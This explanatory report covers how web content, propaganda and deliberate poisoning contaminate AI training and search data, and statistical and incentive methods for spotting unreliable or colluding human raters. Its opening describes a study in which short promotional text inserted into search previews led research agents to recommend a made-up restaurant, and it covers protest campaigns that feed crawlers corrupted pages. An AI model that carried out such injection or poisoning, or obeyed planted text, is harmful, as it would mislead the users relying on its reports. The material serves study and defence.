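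The study covered research agents, which run many searches and then write a report with sources. For related questions, the agents often found the same few Reddit threads or other pages that anyone can add to. The researchers intercepted the search results and added short promotional texts, without changing the real pages. In one example, 12 words added to the preview of a Reddit thread led an agent to recommend a restaurant in Austin that does not exist.

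When the search engine returned an altered preview, 38 to 51% of the reports mentioned the promoted name. The rate was 30 to 53% when the agents read full threads, although the added text made up at most 4% of each thread. These results come from three open research systems. The researchers could not run the full attack on commercial systems without posting false content on the live web.

After publicity about an early version of the study, a Reddit community about medical supplements realised promoters were targeting it and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions about supplements and found that altering a single page could get an agent to recommend a made-up compound 10% of the time. Ignoring all user-written content would have blocked the attack, but it also made the reports worse.

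All this concerns look-up, but Reddit has also licensed its posts to OpenAI, so a promotional comment written for today's search results could later become training data. Old posts can also cause errors without any promotional motive. Google's AI summaries once suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

### State media and propaganda networks

A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda aims to get false claims into both AI training data and live search results, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Heise's *Poisoning training data* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and other chatbots repeated Russian propaganda in NewsGuard's tests. The chatbots may have found those claims through live search, so the tests do not prove that the network reached their training data.

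There is some evidence that propaganda has reached at least one public training collection. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Nvidia's Nemotron collection and found 30 contaminated documents per million in the part labelled high-quality and two per million in the part labelled low-quality. If his count is right, the quality filter was more likely to label propaganda high-quality than other text, perhaps because the propaganda resembled ordinary news. The count doesn't show whether these documents changed a model.

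The best evidence of an effect on deployed models comes from a study of ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in place.

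The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other Chinese state news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, which suggests that the scripting mattered and not only the language or topic. However, the most recent training data usually has extra influence on a model, so the same articles might have less effect if they were mixed into a pretraining set.

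Outsiders can't see what commercial models trained on, so the evidence about them is indirect. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10% of the time when given the first half. Waight and colleagues report on the project's website that human judges in a blind comparison rated the Chinese answer to a political question as more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of cases.

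Across 37 countries, models' answers were also more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The pattern remained when the team repeated the test with GPT-5.5, as Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* shows for 38 countries. Messing, one of the researchers, says newer models complete the state-media phrases much more often than older ones did.

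The researchers acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations. For example, Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China even where the state has no influence over them. Together, the results are still fairly convincing. The team found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models in the past. Governments had published free propaganda for human readers, and crawlers collected it.

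Publishers who block crawlers can make this problem worse. Li and colleagues sorted the state media in FineWeb's English pages into government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters. The controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came after publishers began blocking crawlers, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold. The figures depend on how one classifies outlets such as Voice of America, and a 2022 classification gives a rise from 33% to 82%. All state media made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the change matters most on subjects that few other sites cover.

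### Poisoning as protest

Some people are trying to make AI models worse by corrupting their training data. In January 2026, a group of AI industry insiders launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to corrupted training data. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* says the group was alarmed by what AI companies were building. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that hoped to make chatbots too unreliable to use. Its members share a motive with the Stack Overflow users who altered their own answers, but they add new text rather than damage existing posts.

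*Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, puts links to poisoned pages on every forum page shown to logged-out visitors. Human readers can't see the links, and by default a file on the site tells crawlers not to follow them. Crawlers that obey the file will never collect the poisoned pages. The add-on targets developers whose crawlers ignore the file, partly to punish them for breaking the site's rules.

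No deployed model is known to have become worse because of this campaign. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that its effect would depend largely on the text. Filters and rewriting would probably remove obvious nonsense, but they would be less likely to remove fluent, incorrect explanations. If the protesters succeeded, they would harm the models' users as well as the companies.

### When a language has few writers

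A source can be badly wrong even when its contributors mean well. In 2020, Scots speakers noticed that an American teenager who wanted to help but knew little Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia, often by giving English words a Scottish-looking spelling. Several other small Wikipedias contain articles that contributors machine-translated but could not check themselves.

Wikipedia may be one of the few large sources for such a language, so a translation model trained on it would learn the invented spellings and the translation errors as if they were correct. People might then use that model to write more articles, and the next model would learn from those. It is hard to say how much this has damaged real translation systems, because developers rarely publish exactly which pages they trained on.

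Li and colleagues' figures show that a few publishers can supply a large share of the web pages in a small language. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual version, and government-controlled outlets alone supply about 10%. In Chinese, which has far more web pages, all state media together supply 0.2%. State media also supply 6.8% of Māori pages and 6.4% of Scottish Gaelic pages, but these all come from independent public broadcasters, whose journalists presumably know the language well. A developer who capped every large source at the same share would lose some of the best text in those two languages.

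## How can unreliable contributors be found when the right answers are unknown?

Developers who collect labels or ratings can compare an account's answers with a few known correct answers, its own earlier answers, or everyone else's answers. None of these comparisons catches every kind of bad work.

### Gold questions

Buyers often mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know, like the control words in reCAPTCHA. Someone guessing between two options gets five of them right only about 3% of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>). But a careful rater who is right 95% of the time still gets at least one of the five wrong in 23% of tests. A longer test with a lower pass mark is fairer. If 16 out of 20 is enough, the careful rater almost always passes and the guesser passes less than 1% of the time. Someone who reads half the tasks and guesses the rest still passes about 32% of the time.

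To make gold questions for preference data, the buyer must find pairs of answers with a clear winner. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, picked the pairs on which a reward model was most certain. In most of the six public datasets, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, in the same format as ordinary tasks so that workers can't recognise them. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, these hidden questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than questions with an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option".

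Easy gold questions mainly test attention. A rater who is biased towards long answers can pass them, and so can one who lies only about a particular brand of rice cooker. An AI model that is right 98% of the time gets all five right in 90% of tests, more often than the careful rater. Gold questions alone would therefore not have caught the contractors who used chatbots to work on OpenAI projects.

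Survey researchers have looked for tests that people pass and AI agents fail. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 and found five that worked well. These checked how respondents typed and pasted, looked for software-like behaviour on the page, hid instructions in transparent text that only an AI agent would read, and asked for knowledge that AI models have but few people do. Only 2.4% of 211 people who took the survey in person failed any of the five, while the commercial AI agents with simple instructions failed at least one every time. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

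An earlier study funded by Prolific gave lower figures, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had built an AI agent that could pass as a survey participant, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detector. The two studies also differed in method. The first counted anyone who failed one of five tests, which could include people who had merely pasted text, and the second used only participants with high approval ratings. Both found that Mechanical Turk was much worse than the other platforms.

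One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance, was never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so nobody would make money with it at present. A bigger problem for training data is that these tests may miss people who ask a chatbot and then enter its answer themselves. Tests based on typing are also of little use when the task is only to click on the better of two replies.

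### Agreement beyond chance

Buyers who have no known answers can measure how often raters agree, but the raw figure can mislead. Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot replies, each marks 90 as safe and 10 as unsafe, and they agree on 84. If they had handed out the same labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the amount by which the observed agreement exceeds chance and divides it by the largest possible excess:

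κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both raters had marked half the replies as safe, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and for numerical scales, even when some answers are missing.

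The League of Legends juror who always voted "punish" would have had a kappa of 0, despite matching most verdicts. Careless raters, vague instructions and difficult tasks can all lower kappa, so a low value doesn't identify the cause. Raters can also have a high kappa because they all like long answers or all consult the same chatbot.

### Asking an expert, or asking twice

A company can check a rater by having an expert redo some of the rater's work, but this works poorly for preferences because careful people often disagree. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer reply A and 30% reply B. A careful rater would then agree with a careful expert only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a rater who guesses at random would agree 50% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated that on three of four public datasets, even an ideal check would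 need roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per rater. If each rater does 1,000 comparisons a week, experts would have to redo 10% to 50% of a week's work, so it may make more sense to hire them to do the rating.

They suggest showing raters some of the same pairs twice. If η is the share of tasks that a rater does carefully, and δ measures how much a careful rater wavers, then:

P(same answer both times) = ½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

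With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats the same answer 95% of the time, a rater who is careful half the time does so 72.5% of the time, and a guesser 50%. These gaps are much easier to detect, and a rater with unusual tastes is not penalized. But consistent liars also pass, as do people who copy from a chatbot that gives the same verdict each time. Careful people who have no settled opinion can also fail, and some of the raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied may fit that description.

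### Estimating answers and error rates together

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the true answers and each person's error rates at the same time. Many researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods, according to *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018). For yes-or-no tasks it works like this:

1. Take the majority's answer to each task as a first guess at the truth.
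2. Compare each contributor's answers with these guesses, and work out how often the contributor is wrong when the answer is "yes" and when it is "no".
3. Use these error rates to calculate a new probability for each answer, so that accurate contributors count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

In step 3, suppose one contributor who is 90% accurate says "yes" and two who are 60% accurate say "no". The first contributor's vote favours "yes" by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Each of the other votes favours "no" by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, so together they favour "no" by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 2.25 in favour of "yes", which makes "yes" 80% likely even though the majority said "no".

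This assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common. If only one task in ten has the answer "yes", the same three votes make "yes" 31% likely. Dawid and Skene's method also estimates how common each answer is.

It may seem odd that anyone could work out the 90% without an answer key. The information is in how often people agree. If two contributors have accuracies a and b and make independent errors, they agree in ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of cases. Doubling this and subtracting one gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1). In the example, the accurate contributor agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time, so the three products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives:

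(2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

So a is either 0.9 or 0.1, because the votes would look the same if the first contributor were nearly always wrong and the other two usually wrong. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the first solution, which is correct as long as most people do better than chance.

The method also needs a lot of data. With 100 shared tasks, chance alone can move each agreement rate by about ten percentage points in either direction, more than the gap between 58% and 52%. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) found that the method has both advantages and pitfalls compared with a simple majority vote.

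### When colluders look like experts

The calculation above depends on people making mistakes independently. Suppose six honest contributors are each right 70% of the time, and one person runs three more accounts that all give the same random answer to each task and are right 50% of the time. The table shows the results of a simplified version of the method, which gives each account a single accuracy and accepts the likelier answer in every round.

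| Round | Estimated accuracy of each honest contributor | Estimated accuracy of each colluding account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote) | 66% | 78% |
| 2 | 56% | 94% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |

The three accounts vote together, so they often decide the majority and appear to be right. The method then gives them more weight, and in the second round they lose only when all six honest people vote against them. By the third round they win every time, and the honest contributors appear to be guessing. A system that gave more weight to Overwatch jurors who had agreed with past verdicts would have the same weakness.

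*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) notes that the damage done by a group of colluding workers depends on the group's size. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers added colluding workers until harmful workers supplied half of all labels. A voting method that accounted for how likely each worker was to answer a task remained more accurate than a simple majority vote. But the colluders answered every task, which probably made their influence easier to reduce.

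A buyer can also look for inconsistent rates of agreement. The three accounts always agree with each other, which under the formula would mean that they are always right. If so, they should agree with the honest contributors 70% of the time, but they do so only 50% of the time. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method that uses such inconsistencies to divide contributors into two groups. The buyer can't tell from the votes which group is honest, so they must either know one trustworthy contributor or assume that most contributors are honest. The method then combines the suspects' answers into a single vote instead of counting each account separately.

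This approach needs more than four honest contributors for yes-or-no tasks, and a larger number when tasks have more possible answers. It also assumes that colluders can't see how honest people voted.

People who consult the same chatbot produce a similar pattern even if they have never been in contact. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) scores workers by how much they agree beyond what an AI model's answers explain. The buyer has a model label the tasks, then groups them by label. Within each group, a worker gains a point for agreeing with another worker on the same task and loses one if their answer to that task matches the other worker's answer to a different task.

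Suppose a model labels 100 comments "toxic" and 80 of them are. A worker who copies the model answers "toxic" every time. That worker agrees with a colleague as often on different comments as on the same comment, so the average score, which is the difference between those two rates, is zero. Two people who each read the comments and are right 90% of the time agree 82% of the time on the same comment but only 62% of the time on different comments, so their score is about 0.2.

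Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked the assumptions on two sets of subjective labels using five common models. The method can detect people who copy some or all of their answers, but it doesn't reliably detect those who form their own opinion and then adjust it to match the chatbot's. It works best when the buyer and the worker use the same model. An honest worker who happened to agree with the model on every answer would also score zero.

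### Meta's helpers and trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tested whether a model could learn from the public when some people wanted to mislead it. They took remarks that crowd workers had labelled safe or unsafe, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and corrupted half the users' labels in one of six ways. They then trained a small model on 200 remarks and tested it on 1,000 others with correct labels.

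They tried to remove the bad labels in two ways. To remove individual remarks, they trained models on part of the data, used them to predict the labels of the rest, and discarded every remark whose predicted label differed from the user's. To remove unreliable users, they discarded everything from users whose labels differed from the predictions too often. They also combined the two by removing the worst users first and then individual remarks from everyone else.

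The table shows the resulting error rates, averaged over safe and unsafe remarks so that guessing gives 50%. In the last column, the researchers removed all the incorrect labels and no others, which is possible only in an experiment.

| Dishonest half of the users | No removal | By example | By user | Both | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all users honest) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Troll: reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
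| Master troll: the same, with hard-to-judge remarks | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe troll: calls everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe troll: calls everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy troll: labels 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight troll: submits subtle unsafe remarks as safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

With ordinary trolls, combined removal cut the error from 31% to 12%, fairly close to the ideal 8%. A user's record helps because a single disagreement is weak evidence. If the predictions are right 70% of the time, they will disagree with 30% of an honest user's labels and 62% of a troll's. Removing everyone with at least five disagreements in ten labels would then remove about 87% of trolls and 15% of honest users. Removing whole users also discards the trolls' correct labels, which may be why this method did worse alone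 than in combination.

Even the combined method discarded a lot of good data. It found 83% of the ordinary trolls' false labels, but 46% of what it removed was correct.

Filtering failed against the gaslight trolls, who submitted only unsafe remarks and labeled them all safe. Five of the six methods that Ju and colleagues tested raised the error from 21% to between 28% and 38%. The sixth, which kept every remark but blended the users' labels with the model's own predictions during training, left it at 21%. The predictions came from models trained on the same corrupted data, so those models could learn that unsafe remarks were safe and then reject the honest labels. This fits the finding that only 29% of the labels removed by example-level filtering were false.

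The loss of honest data can't explain the worst result, though, because removal by user discarded only false labels in this test and the error still rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the difficulty came from the subtle remarks, none of which had a correct label, and from how one-sided the data were, but they did not establish the cause.

The trolls were simulated and made up half the users in a very small dataset. The figures show which methods can fail, and how, but they don't predict the error rate of a commercial chatbot.

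### What real users typed to BlenderBot 3

Meta also collected data from real people by putting a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, asked three crowd workers to judge each message in a sample from users, and by majority vote 31% of the messages were bad. The workers classed 42% of the bad messages, or about 13% of the sample, as rude or inappropriate. They classed another 35% of the bad messages as off topic and 21% as nonsensical or incorrect, and these may have come from bored or confused people who meant no harm.

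People who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, which supports judging users by their record. Ju and colleagues tested this on 527 messages from 81 conversations. An existing program for detecting unsafe language identified bad messages better when they also considered the sender's other messages.

Users could also give the chatbot's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Crowd workers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes, but a reply counted as disliked if even one of three workers objected to it, which favoured dislikes. If each worker independently objected to just 11% of the replies that users had liked, about 30% of those replies would get at least one objection. The 30% disagreement therefore doesn't show that many of the likes were dishonest. Shuster, Xu and colleagues did not settle how much of it came from hostile users.

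### Rater reliability in preference data

Researchers have recently adapted Dawid and Skene's method to the comparisons used to train chatbots. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes a version with three possible verdicts: A is better, B is better, or they tie. It estimates how often each rater gives each verdict, depending on which verdict is correct, then works out the most probable correct verdict for every pair. It leaves out of the training any comparisons that are probably ties.

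The new method produced many more ties than simple averaging. The share rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. By this method's estimate, many apparent preferences were too uncertain to use.

The remaining comparisons then receive different weights in training. The weight is 0.88 if five equally reliable raters all choose A and 0.51 if they split three to two, whereas ordinary DPO treats both cases the same.

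Combining the method with DPO on MultiPref raised the win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The win rate of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Dropping the comparisons that raters said they were least confident about, without using the method, brought the Llama model to 45.2%, about half the gain it got from the method.

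With three possible verdicts, guessing gives a reliability score of about 0.33, not the 0.5 that applies to a choice between two. The very low scores in MultiPref came mainly from people who had rated too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a developer who banned them might be banning newcomers. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first rating of each pair as the work of one person, the second as the work of another, and so on. Those scores therefore don't describe individuals.

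### When disagreement is not error

All the methods that estimate accuracy from votes assume that each task has one right answer. That assumption is reasonable for a question like whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat. But raters may disagree about many chatbot replies because they want different things.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer short replies and 30 prefer detailed ones, and all of them follow their preference in 80% of comparisons. The majority will nearly always favour the short reply, so Dawid and Skene's method will estimate that the 30 are only 20% accurate. It will then treat a vote for the detailed reply from one of the 30 as evidence, at odds of 4 to 1, that the short one is better.

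*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment* describes its "true preference" as a statistical summary that doesn't require everyone to share one correct answer. But the minority's votes still lose their influence when the summary becomes the training target. Leaving out probable ties avoids forcing a choice on evenly divided questions, though the model then learns nothing about what either side wanted.

Another response is to allow different right answers for different groups of raters, or even for individuals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) surveys several reward models of this kind. In the example, the developer would estimate one set of scores for people who like short replies and another for those who like detail. Both groups would then be equally reliable, since each follows its own preference 80% of the time. The chatbot could adapt to each user,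 or the developer could choose a compromise knowing what each group would lose.

Separate groups need more data, because each has fewer ratings to learn from. A method that looks for groups might also find patterns in noise, such as ratings from people with no settled opinion.

The method can also protect dishonest raters. Thirty employees who always favour their company's rice cooker look much like thirty people who sincerely prefer it. If the developer treats them as a minority with its own taste, their votes will shape the answers given to anyone the system places in that group. Treating them as unreliable will suppress the votes of real minorities too. Repeated questions won't separate the two groups, because both answer consistently. The developer needs information from outside the votes, such as who the raters are and who pays them.

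## Can rewards be designed so that honesty pays?

A developer who can't tell which raters are dishonest from their votes can try to change what the votes earn. If someone will eventually learn the right answer, the developer can pay raters for being right. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, considers this the better method wherever it is possible. But nobody can look up which of two chatbot replies is better, so the developer can only compare each rater's answer with other raters' answers. Economists have designed a family of payment rules, called peer prediction, for this situation.

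### Paying people to match

The simplest rule rewards contributors when they give the same answer as someone else. The ESP Game did this with points, and the League of Legends Tribunal did it with game currency. Suppose two raters check chatbot replies for safety and earn 10 cents whenever they agree. If both mark every reply "safe" without reading it, they always get paid, whereas two careful raters would sometimes disagree and earn less.

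When people are rewarded for matching each other's answers, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to always give the same uninformative answer. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) explains that anyone who gives a different answer matches nobody and so earns nothing.

Paying people to match someone else's answer can reward a false answer even when everyone else is honest. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gives an example in which half of all products are good. Buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who dislikes a product should conclude that it is probably bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it. If she is paid for matching the next buyer's answer, she can expect to earn more by saying that she liked it.

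### Paying for a good prediction

Miller and colleagues proposed treating each report as a forecast of another person's report. In their example, the next buyer has a 71% chance of liking the product if the previous buyer liked it, and a 54% chance if the previous buyer disliked it. The operator calculates these forecasts, so buyers only have to say whether they liked the product. Each buyer earns the logarithm of the probability her forecast gave to the next buyer's report.

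For the buyer who disliked the product, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. The operator can add a fixed amount to make the payments positive, or scale them up to make effort worthwhile, and the honest report will still score higher on average.

This works only if the operator knows how common good products are and how often buyers like good and bad ones, and if the buyers share those beliefs. Among products of the same quality, one buyer's impression must not help predict another's. A buyer must also have no other information about what the next person will say. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a funding panel who knows what computer scientists tend to like. If her report will be compared with a computer scientist's, she may earn a higher reward by shifting it towards that person's taste.

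Everyone saying "liked" every time is also an equilibrium, and it gives each buyer a score of −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proof that when two people answer a single yes-or-no question, any rule that asks only for their answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium that rewards them more for answers that carry no information.

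### The Bayesian truth serum

The operator doesn't need to know people's beliefs in advance under the rule that Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced. Contributors give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share)

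The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. If 30% of raters vote for reply B but the predicted share was 20%, each vote for B scores log(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41, and each vote for A scores log(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted favours honesty because people can treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who prefers B has one more reason than other people to think B is popular. She should therefore expect the crowd to underestimate B's popularity, and so expect an honest vote for B to score well even if she thinks she is in the minority.

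The argument assumes that people start with the same beliefs and that everyone with the same opinion draws the same conclusion from it. According to Lehmann, public datasets show that people's starting beliefs often differ widely. The original rule also needs many answers to each question, although later versions work with two or three. A developer who buys only one label per comparison can't use any version. People can also still coordinate on false answers, since the scores stay the same if everyone swaps A and B in both their votes and their predictions.

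### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Someone who always says "safe" agrees with other people about everything, including unrelated replies. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used this to separate informed agreement from blind agreement. Their rule pays:

agreement on a shared task − agreement on unrelated tasks

Suppose, as in the toxic comment example, that the right answer is "yes" in 80% of tasks and that two people are each independently right 90% of the time. They then agree on 82% of shared tasks. Each says "yes" 74% of the time, so their answers to two unrelated tasks match in 0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.26 = 62% of cases.

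| What both people do | Agreement on a shared task | Agreement on unrelated tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task honestly | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "yes" at random 74% of the time | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Copy one chatbot that says "yes" 74% of the time | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Always saying "yes" earns nothing against an honest partner either, because the answers match 74% of the time on both kinds of task. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that making full effort and answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their proof applies to yes-or-no tasks that have a true answer, where each person completes several tasks and doesn't know whose answers theirs will be compared with.

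The proof also assumes that someone who makes no effort can only guess. That assumption fails in the last row of the table, where copying earns almost twice as much as honest work. A developer could subtract the agreement that a chatbot's answers explain, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues do in their detection method, but would have to guess which chatbot people are using.

Honest work also earns little when nearly all the answers are the same. If 98% of replies are safe, the honest score falls from 0.20 to 0.025, so the developer has to pay eight times as much per point to keep the same incentive. In the original example, if the developer estimates unrelated agreement from one pair of answers at a time, bad luck will leave about one honest person in five with a total score of zero or less after ten tasks.

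### When a lie earns money elsewhere

All these rules assume that contributors care only about the payment. Suppose a match pays 10 cents, and an honest answer matches 80% of the time and a false one 20%. Honesty then earns 8 cents on average and lying earns 2, so honesty is worth 6 cents more. Anyone who can gain more than 6 cents elsewhere from a false answer does better by lying. In general, the threshold is:

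payment for a match × (chance that the honest answer matches − chance that the false one does)

The threshold falls when other people are lying too. If a fifth of the other raters work for the same rice-cooker maker and always vote for its product, an honest answer matches 64% of the time and a false one 36%, so the threshold is only 2.8 cents. Once such raters exceed 37.5% of the total, a false answer earns more on average than an honest one.

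Miller and colleagues suggest increasing the payments until they outweigh the conflict of interest, but this quickly gets expensive. If a false vote is worth $20 to the maker, a match has to pay more than $33, and the developer has to offer that to every rater because it doesn't know which ones the maker has paid. An honest answer would then cost about $27 on average, compared with the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for a human comparison.

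Deposits raise the threshold without raising average pay. If raters also lose 10 cents of their deposit for each mismatch, honest raters earn an average of 6 cents per answer and dishonest raters lose 6, so the threshold doubles to 12 cents. But honest raters lose money on one answer in five, and many may refuse to work on those terms.

A good reputation can serve as a much larger deposit. If a rater expects to earn another $2,000 on a platform and thinks a false answer carries a 1% risk of dismissal, the expected loss from lying is $20. That loss is close to zero for someone with fifty new accounts.

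Audits can deter lying even if other raters are dishonest. If the developer checks 2% of answers and always recognises a lie, a $20 bribe fails only if a caught rater loses more than $1,000. Checking 20% lowers the required loss to $100. Dasgupta and Ghosh considered random checks too wasteful at the scale required, but a developer could concentrate checks on replies that name a product. When raters report preferences, an expert's disagreement is weak evidence of a lie, so the developer would have to judge each rater on many answers.

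The developer can also make a lie less valuable. If only one rating in ten enters training, and raters can't tell which, a false answer that would be worth $20 when used is worth $2 on average. Replacing brand names with neutral labels would prevent an employee from recognising the company's product, unless the description identified it. Miller and colleagues also recommend choosing whose answers to compare at random, after everyone has answered, so that colluders can't arrange a match.

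### How people respond to these payments

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction in an online game with 1,988 workers from Mechanical Turk. Small groups played for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, a house secretly gave every player one of two kinds of sweet, and each player then claimed to have received one kind or the other. The chances of each kind depended on the type of house, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had. Each player's bonus depended on how their claims compared with other players' claims. A separate group played alone for a flat rate.

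| Payment | Average bonus if all are honest | Bonus if all give the best-paid fixed answers | Games that ended in fixed answers | Players honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one other player | $0.91 | $1.50 | About 46% | About 15% |
| No single shared answer is stable | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | Under 5% | 20% |
| Shared answers pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | 16% |
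| Flat rate | $0.90 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Two thirds |

Under the first rule, players learned to coordinate on the uninformative answer that paid the most, even though they could not talk to each other. Better rules stopped the coordination but did not make people honest, and many players seemed to choose almost at random. Most people on the flat rate told the truth, although lying would not have lowered their pay.

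The game was a hard test of the theory. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that honesty took little effort and that nobody had told the players honesty was an equilibrium. The same groups played together for many rounds, which made coordination easier, and the instructions presented false claims as acceptable. The flat-rate players couldn't see anyone else's claims, so the pay may not explain the whole difference. In real labelling, where honest work takes effort, a flat rate gives people less reason to do it well.

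Experiments with the Bayesian truth serum have had more encouraging results, but most of them tested only the effect of telling people that honesty would earn them the most. Lehmann found that researchers usually said this without explaining the scoring. In one study he reviews, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included made-up ones, and paid some of them for every name they claimed to know. Those people claimed to know more of the made-up names, but the effect almost disappeared when the researchers also told them that honest answers would earn the most. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The same kind of statement reduced the hypothetical figure to 66%.

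The statement may therefore work whichever formula is used. It is also not strictly true, since honesty pays best only if other people are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. Someone who answers one survey may never find this out, but a contributor who labels thousands of replies might, by comparing their answers with their pay.

A few studies have tested these payments. Baillon and colleagues fully explained a payment rule called peer betting to participants, but didn't tell them that honesty was the best strategy. Participants paid under this rule did more unpaid chores to get useful information than those paid a flat rate, but fewer than those paid for being right. In another study, a closely related rule had no effect on honesty. After reviewing the evidence, Lehmann concluded that he could not yet recommend these mechanisms for practical use.

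Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked members of a community in India which local business owners would make the best use of a cash grant. People had an outside interest in the result, and they distorted their predictions when these could affect who got the money. According to a description of the study, simple incentives helped correct this, including letting other people hear each report and making small payments for agreeing with the community's consensus. Neighbours can hold an obvious lie against the speaker if they hear it, whereas online raters usually don't know each other.

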